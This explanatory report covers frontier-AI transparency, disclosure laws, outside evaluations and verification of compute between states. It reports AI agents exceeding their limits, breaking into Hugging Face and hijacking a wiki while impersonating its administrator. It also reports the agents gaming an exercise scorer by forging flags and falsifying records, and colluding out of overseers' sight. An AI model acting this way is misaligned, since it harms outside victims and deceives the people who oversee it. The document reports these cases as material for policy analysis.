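# Transparency in AI development as an international norm, and how to include every country in the AI transition

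## What are the two problems, and how are they connected?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, almost all of them in the United States and China, build these models, but the results will affect everyone else too. Advanced AI is starting to change economies, governments and the balance of power between countries. People who write about how to get through this period, the AI transition, repeatedly make two demands: that those who build frontier AI let other countries see what they are doing, and that every country have a share in the technology and a say over it.

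Both demands are hard to meet. Developers have commercial and military reasons for secrecy, and the resources needed to build a frontier model are expensive and found in few places. Knowing roughly how a company makes such a model helps explain both obstacles.

### How a frontier model comes about

Building an AI system takes chips, data, methods and specialists. A developer first gathers an enormous amount of text, images and code, much of it from the internet, and cleans it up. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then run for weeks or months to train the model to predict this material. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, which are called weights. In post-training, developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones until the predictor becomes a system people can use. The specialists decide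 what goes into the data, how to design the model and what to reward. A leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

All of that is training. Inference is running the finished model for its users. It also needs chips, and more than it used to, because recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. So a country with little compute, the computing power that AI runs on, cannot train a frontier model and has to rent somebody else's capacity to use one at scale.

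Developers guard model weights and algorithmic secrets most closely. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. To steal the weights, a thief has to move a very large file over a cable or on a disk, whereas someone can memorize a method and leave with it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, calls algorithmic progress "often memorizable". Because of this difference, it proposes publishing nearly all frontier research while keeping the weights secure.

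Other developers give the weights away. Anyone can download, run and adapt such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a forty-member body that the UN General Assembly set up, points out that outsiders still cannot reproduce the model, because they lack the training data and other components. The Panel says projects that open up the whole development process are rare.

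### Transparency toward whom

Calling a developer transparent is vague unless one specifies what it discloses and to whom. The four audiences that matter are the developer's own government, other governments, outside experts, and the public. One audience can have access to a fact that another does not, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

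Anthropic (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company held back a general release and shared the model with partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could start fixing the flaws. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials beforehand on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had talked with Anthropic about how the model worked but had no direct access to it. Most experts outside Anthropic and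 the partner companies could not use the model, and the public heard about only a fraction of the flaws.

That last restriction was justified because most of the flaws could still be exploited. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99% of them were unpatched on the day of the announcement, and a published description of an unpatched flaw gives attackers much of what they need to use it. Anthropic instead issued cryptographic commitments, which are digital fingerprints of a document that let anyone check later that the text existed at the time and hasn't been altered since. This allowed the company to delay disclosure without making the public rely on its word forever.

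Who gets access can also change. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that September, it gave early access to comparable American organisations but not to the British institute, according to a Financial Times report that TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was only just starting to test the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

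One audience can learn from another, up to a point. The British institute published its April results, so anyone could read that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that the danger of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the report along with non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support the claim. The public can read both documents but cannot check METR's reading of the private material, so for that part they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

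### What a norm is

Most of this access came by invitation. A norm would make it something states expect of each other. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the standard account of how norms develop, defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". An international norm sets such a standard for states, whether or not a treaty requires it. Finnemore and Sikkink also offer a practical test for whether a norm exists, based on whether states make excuses for breaking it. The United States felt it had to explain why it kept using land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody thought mines were wrong.

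Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm. In the first, a few advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. If enough governments agree, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads fast, because states copy each other and put pressure on the holdouts. Finnemore and Sikkink call this second stage a norm cascade, and they think that legitimacy, conformity and self-esteem drive it. In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit and people stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, and then some forty-eight more followed within twenty years. Many norms never reach the tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. That threshold is a rule of thumb from past cases, and nobody has a good theory of why it should hold.

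A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it can support a norm by spelling out what counts as a violation. But norms can also spread without a treaty and influence states that haven't joined one. Women's suffrage began to spread rapidly before any international rules required it, and the United States felt the need to justify staying out of the land-mine treaty.

A national law is different again because a government can enforce it, but only on those within its reach. The EU's AI Act works the same way, and gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. A US executive order of June 2026 instead provides for developers to voluntarily give the US government a preview of new models before any other country, and the threshold for which models count is classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think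 tank RUSI, treats this contrast as the central issue. Neither instrument makes it normal for the US government to share information with a country like Kenya.

Transparency about frontier AI looks like a norm in its earliest stage, when advocates are still trying to persuade governments. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sounded like such an advocate when he called the British institute's exclusion a "worrying precedent" after the Mythos 5.1 episode. But TNW found no public explanation from Anthropic, and the British government did not criticise the company directly. Governments often keep their complaints private, so this isn't conclusive. Still, the episode produced little of the open disapproval and excuse-making that Finnemore and Sikkink would look for.

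Counting states could mislead here anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A hundred countries could promise to open up their frontier AI projects and change nothing, if none of them has one. The political scientist Petrova finds that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm take off. The land-mine precedent is less encouraging for AI, because France and Britain, which joined the mine ban, produced mines and could stop. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading AI models, so those two countries hold most of what there is to disclose.

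### What including every country can mean

People use "inclusion" to mean at least four things: access to AI, a share of the wealth it produces, the ability to build it, and a say in the rules for it. A country can have one of these without the others.

Access is the easiest to grant and to withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber-defenders in partner countries, and Anthropic ended up suspending both models for everyone. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Access had given foreign customers no control over the models and no formal part in either decision.

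Access also does not bring wealth by itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a chain that runs from the technology to access, then to adoption in workplaces, then to wider diffusion, and only then to economic results, and it can break at any point. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and thousands kept their sight because an existing care network could treat the patients at risk. In a district without eye clinics, the same software would have identified people at risk with no clinic there to treat them. Wealth can also come without access. Europe is home to ASML, which dominates the market for the machines that print advanced chips, but ENISA still waited months for access to Mythos.

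The ability to build frontier AI gives a country the most independence and requires by far the most resources. The Panel suspects that countries may need to form coalitions to pool enough money, chips, energy and talent. By contrast, a country could in principle have a say in the rules without owning any chips.

In practice, the same countries tend to face several exclusions at once. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) discusses marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania, roughly the group that other writers call the Global South. These countries depend on AI systems that companies designed for other places, and then face pressure to follow rules they did not write, such as the EU's. Okolo and Raji argue that economic power and power over the rules reinforce each other. That description seems right, but fixing one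 exclusion would not necessarily fix the others. Cheap access to foreign models could well deepen the dependence they object to, and the Panel also warns that countries may gain access while losing practical control over standards and safeguards.

### How each demand depends on the other

A country cannot consent to or prepare for AI development it cannot see. When Mythos appeared, Claudia Plattner, the head of the BSI, said that whether such powerful tools would eventually reach the open market was an urgent question. Her agency had to consider it based on conversations with the company. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, warning that they and their citizens lose influence over where AI leads for as long as it develops without common rules (UN News, 2026). But governments can hardly propose sensible rules for systems they know only from announcements.

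Transparency also depends on inclusion, because information is of little use to people who can't examine it. According to the Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Repeating something like the British institute's 32-step test requires people who can build a simulated network and interpret what happens on it, and enough compute to run the model through it many times. Some checks also require the developer to give evaluators access to the model's internals. For example, one way of estimating whether a model is being honest is to read its internal activity while it answers.

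Transparency might also directly help more countries take part in the AI transition. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the AI 2040 plan, argues in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that if developers stopped racing and published their research, other companies and countries would naturally catch up. This is plausible for countries that already have data centres and engineers, but a country with neither would gain nothing from a published training method until somebody supplied the chips.

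The main tension between the two demands is that information shared with outsiders may also help rivals. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts that more transparency would improve public oversight but also leak more methods to covert projects. On balance, it considers bad regulation a greater concern than the leaks. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR employee who likes the idea, concedes that companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China.

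How bad the trade-off is depends on what developers share. From a test result, a neighbouring country can learn what to prepare for, while a competitor learns mainly that the capability is possible. From a training method, the competitor can learn how to build it, and with the weights it has the finished model. Each additional government with access to the sensitive items is another place from which they can leak, so developers and their governments will want to share them with few countries. The countries left out will mostly be those that inclusion is supposed to bring in.

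## What do AI developers disclose today, and who receives it?

Outsiders learn about frontier AI mostly from the companies that build it. The European Union and California now require some of this reporting by law. Elsewhere, it depends on what a company agrees to disclose, and a government without a frontier developer on its territory usually has little to bargain with.

### What the rules require

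Lawmakers pick out the most capable models by the amount of computation that goes into training, because a developer can work this out before anyone has tested the model. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single calculation such as one multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

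| Rule | Threshold | What developers report | Who receives it | Do other countries see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | About 10²³ operations for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Technical documentation, risk assessments, serious incidents | EU AI Office; the public gets a summary of the training data | EU members can; others need a confidentiality agreement |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incidents, risks from internal use | The public and California's Office of Emergency Services | Only the published part |
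| US voluntary framework | Classified | Access to the model before release | US government | No public provision for it |
| OECD reporting framework | None | Answers to a questionnaire about company practices | The public | Yes |

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the 10²⁵ threshold or will cross it. The AI Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a report on each such model, with test results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break it. Most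 of the information developers submit stays with the Commission. Officials must protect trade secrets, and they can share confidential material with a regulator outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees confidentiality.

SB 53 makes more information public. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and a report with every new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe the kind of material they removed and why. More sensitive reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, developers normally send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law lets the office forward these reports to the federal government but provides no similar route to foreign governments. The reports are exempt from public-records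 requests, and everyone else gets an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

The federal framework is the hardest to describe because the government has published so little about it. The June 2026 executive order provides for early access to models, beginning up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this works like licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, November 2026). Foreign governments therefore can't tell which models American officials have examined or what they found.

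The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes some AI developers' disclosures for an international audience. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to show how they follow the code by answering a seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD puts the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. But the questions mostly concern a company's procedures, and nobody audits the replies. Readers in any country can learn that a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, but they may not learn what the latest tests found.

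In China, a company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public files a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not the assessments.

### What developers publish in practice

The best measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover what went into a model, what it can do, and how people use it. Companies can submit information, which the researchers check before awarding points. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored thirteen companies, and the average was 40 out of 100. The average was 37 in the first edition and 58 in the second.

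That fall is partly because the researchers replaced many indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But some long-standing participants also became less open. Meta led the first ranking with 54 points but scored 31 in 2025. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business, although IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and has fewer secrets to protect. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and the effects of their models after release. Governments would especially want to know about those effects to work out how a model will affect their own populations.

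The index scores flagship models that customers can use, but developers also use models internally, increasingly to do AI research, and never release some of them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 and the EU code both touch on internal use without specifying what developers should disclose about it. They propose that developers report, for example, what share of their internal inference goes to these models, how long the models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would also disclose whether they had tried to get a model to fool its own monitors, and would report benchmark scores with every major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner.

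Publishing some of these numbers could do harm. A company that learns a rival has moved most of its compute to automated research may feel it has to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the public general summaries and send the details to regulators and trusted outside experts. This seems reasonable for a figure like the share of compute, which readers would interpret in much the same way. But other governments would get only the summaries unless they also count as trusted recipients.

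Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and sets out the company's argument claim by claim, along with its limitations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights three disclosures from the report. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. It also reported that its filters against helping with biological weapons had not covered a large set of contractor conversations for eleven months. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that gap on their own, and they have no way of knowing which comparable gaps at other companies have gone unreported.

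### What outside evaluators get to see

One remedy is to let independent experts examine what companies don't make public. METR has gone further with this than any other outside group that publishes its results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the group's first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

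The companies kept a good deal of control over the process. METR fixed its questions in advance, company lawyers cleared the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked from the published version. Fixed questions make the four companies easier to compare, but they also make it harder for an evaluator to follow up on something it didn't think to ask about. Lawyers will want the answers to be accurate, but also narrow. The report still reached an uncomfortable conclusion, so it had some value despite these restrictions.

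In METR's later work with Anthropic, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the company's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the public report would therefore probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

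Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has since given up its veto over publication, and that in October it began giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team.

More access did not mean more public evidence. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the important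 evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and nobody outside can check which one is right.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is a serious problem when outside researchers can't see the evidence about a model's risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed standards, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests largely on judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to improve on that judgement or develop standards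 to replace it. Her argument is a reason not to limit the details to trusted experts, at least on questions where the experts themselves disagree about what the details mean. It doesn't address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors, since some of the most informative evidence will probably also be the most commercially valuable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The incident is a good test of these channels because it was serious, harmed another company, and was investigated by several parties.

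OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must hack into a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal server, and on 8 July some discovered that they could leave each other messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

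Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and later published a technical timeline of the intrusion. OpenAI invited the three investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, to its offices on 29 July. The planned two-day visit grew to six days as the investigators asked for more data. OpenAI presented some of its own findings at Black Hat, a security conference, and published a full report in the same week as the investigators published theirs (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The investigators' report came out on 26 August, so people without a contact at either company waited more than six weeks after the attack for the first detailed independent account.

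The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had published for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI added one about whether the exercise had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the company's planned fixes were adequate, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for earlier cases. These investigators could not query the main model, but they read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, far more than any outsider had seen of a comparable incident.

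Wijk and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. They worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, but investigators who depend on companies for future invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether this type applies. The agents did falsify parts of their own records, but as far as the investigators could tell, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not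 people. If OpenAI did file a report, the public can't request it. In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The lawsuit may make public documents that the disclosure rules did not.

Another incident took much longer to become public. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point imitating the administrator's username. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public learned of it in September. The people who ran the wiki could not hold the company to a deadline.

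Outside scrutiny sometimes helps a developer find its own mistakes. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth case after assembling transcripts to share with METR, because its first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases as serious. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own report on an incident during its tests of Mythos 5.

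### How far the norm has come

Few governments can run such tests themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that governments mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. That data may be accurate and still mislead, because developers decide which tests to run and which results to include. The Panel also calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic" and says most UN member states depend on systems they can neither inspect nor audit.

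Public disclosure has made some progress through Finnemore and Sikkink's three stages. California and the EU have turned parts of it into law, and those laws apply to most of the leading American developers. Companies have also started to give reasons when they withhold something, as Anthropic did in November. Finnemore and Sikkink treat giving reasons like this as a sign of a norm, but it may partly be compliance, because SB 53 requires developers to explain some redactions.

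States disclose much less to each other. The American framework informs only the US government, and China's regulator doesn't share its assessments. Neither country has accepted a general duty to notify others about a dangerous model. The EU can share confidential information with foreign regulators but doesn't have to. All of this still belongs to the first stage, and the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, have so far treated early knowledge of frontier AI as an advantage to keep.

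## What would countries have to report to each other, and how could it be checked?

Governments could tell each other a good deal about frontier AI without agreeing to limit it. The table lists six possible duties in order of intrusiveness, from warning another government after a serious accident to accepting permanent foreign inspectors in a country's data centres.

| Duty | Who sends, and who receives | What could expose a false report | What it gives away |
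|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | One government to another | Victims, leaks, intelligence | What the model can do and which safeguards failed |
| Notice of a large training run | One government to another, before the run starts | Power use or chip purchases that don't fit the declared size | When the next model is due and how much compute it gets |
| Safety test results | A developer or its government to a shared technical body | The body repeats the tests | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
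| Declaration of chips | Each government to the shared body | Sales records, satellite images | Total capacity and the location of valuable targets |
| Inspection of a data centre | The host country opens the site, and inspectors report to the shared body | Inspectors see the site for themselves | Site security and other work done there |
| Continuous monitoring | Inspectors or devices on site report to the shared body | Signs of tampering, repeat visits | What companies and government agencies run on the chips |

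Of the six, the United States and China have agreed only on incident reports, and only in outline. The rest are proposals. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers at this Californian nonprofit fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it soon. Their agreement would ultimately ban training new frontier models. Countries that only wanted to know what others were doing could use much of the same reporting and verification system, with much looser thresholds.

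Verification means checking a declaration without having to trust whoever made it. A verifier needs to know whether the declaration is accurate and complete. Completeness is usually harder to check, because inspectors can visit a declared data centre but must first find an undeclared one.

### Incident reports between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a written commitment. According to the Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries will hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and will set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but uses Donald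 Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

Neither passage defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But as of 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue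 on AI*, 2026), so it began alongside talks on tariffs.

A government can only warn others about incidents it knows of. If the US government relied on the incident reports that developers file with California, which are due within 15 days, a "prompt" warning could reach China weeks late. The warning might never come, because even the July break-in at Hugging Face may not have met California's definition of a reportable incident.

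A country is most likely to mislead others by not reporting an incident at all. When an AI system damages something abroad, the victim can go public, as Hugging Face did with its timeline of the attack. When the damage stays inside one company, a foreign government has to hope for a whistleblower or rely on its spies. Still, if AI agents escape their developer's control and attack a network in another country, the country where the incident started has a selfish reason to warn the victim, who may otherwise mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

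Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the outcome of that meeting rests much more on spoken claims. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said they should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

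Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Bessent didn't mention any reporting between the two countries. Even if both leaders meant what he described, neither country would learn how the other's military makes its decisions.

A wider agreement seems further away. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

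### Notice of large training runs

Governments would learn from notice of a training run that another country is developing a powerful model, whereas they receive an incident report only after something has gone wrong. The developer would inform its own government, which would pass on the planned size and date if the run would exceed an agreed number of computing operations.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of their maximum. The developer trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

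100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 35 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 3.5 times California's. The cluster would pass the EU's threshold on the third day of training and California's on the 29th.

Another government can use the same arithmetic to check a notice. It may be able to estimate the number of chips from a site's power supply, and the length of the run from how long the site draws that power. If a country declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a site that could have done ten times as much, the other government has grounds to ask what else the chips were doing. The gap wouldn't prove a violation, because the same chips can also serve a model to millions of users.

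A notice can omit how the developer trains its model, but competitors still learn from it when to expect its next model and how much compute the developer is committing to it. Companies would rather keep both private.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find better methods. At that rate, a model that takes 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ in a year and less than 4 × 10²⁵ in two. After little more than a year, a developer could train an equally capable model without reaching California's threshold.

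Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate. These rates also come from a period when people did most of the research, and AI now does a growing share of it.

Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. Cutting it to a third each year would take it from 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²³ in five years, and many more developers would have to file notices. If this continued long enough, ordinary computers would become powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

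Someone also needs the authority to change the threshold quickly. A closely related draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would let the head of a new international agency change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. The draft also sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, which would cover a developer who trains an existing model much further.

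### Safety test results

The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Test results are more useful to a government that has to prepare for the model, but they are also more sensitive. A rival that sees a high score on a hacking test learns what the sender might be able to do to it. A report of failed safeguards may help people misuse the model.

Scher and colleagues would therefore have a shared technical body run tests itself, in its own facilities or at monitored data centres. Member governments might learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but would not get access to each other's models. The body's director could release more detail to governments or the public if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Scher and colleagues compare this arrangement to START I, a nuclear arms treaty under which the United States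 and the Soviet Union shared data from their missile tests.

Repeating a test is a good way to catch an invented score, but it doesn't help much if the test is a poor measure. Two rival governments would struggle to agree on questions that evaluators still have to settle by judgement, such as whether a model might try to escape human control. They would probably do better to start with tests that have a clear result, like whether a model can break into a simulated network.

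### Chips and data centres

Chips are easier to count than AI abilities are to measure, because frontier training needs so many chips and only a few companies make them. MIRI's agreement and the related draft treaty would require countries to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A country would have to declare three standard servers in one building if each held eight H100s.

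This is a very low limit. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most either document would allow for a training run. But they would need less than three weeks to perform 10²², the level at which a run would need approval.

Verifiers could compare a country's declaration with the sales records of chip and server makers. Satellites can help them spot large sites, because a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent usually has a big footprint, its own electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. Smaller clusters are much harder to see, so verifiers would depend more on sales records, tips and inspections.

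A full declaration would show a rival what to attack in a war. China would have another reason to hold back, because the United States restricts which chips it can buy, and a complete list would show Washington which ones had got past its export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened these controls again, including for chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that big disputes over chips and export controls remained. As long as the controls are in place, Beijing will see a request for a chip declaration as a way of enforcing them.

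Inspections are meant to settle doubts that records and satellites can't. Scher and colleagues borrow challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request a visit to any site in another member's territory. Under their draft, an accused country would have to acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The chemical weapons treaty allows ten days, which Scher and colleagues consider too slow for AI.

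Inspectors inside a building can easily tell whether it is a data centre, but working out what the chips did last month is much harder. A visit may also expose other customers' equipment and the site's security. An accusing country that asks to see a particular building reveals that its intelligence services have noticed it.

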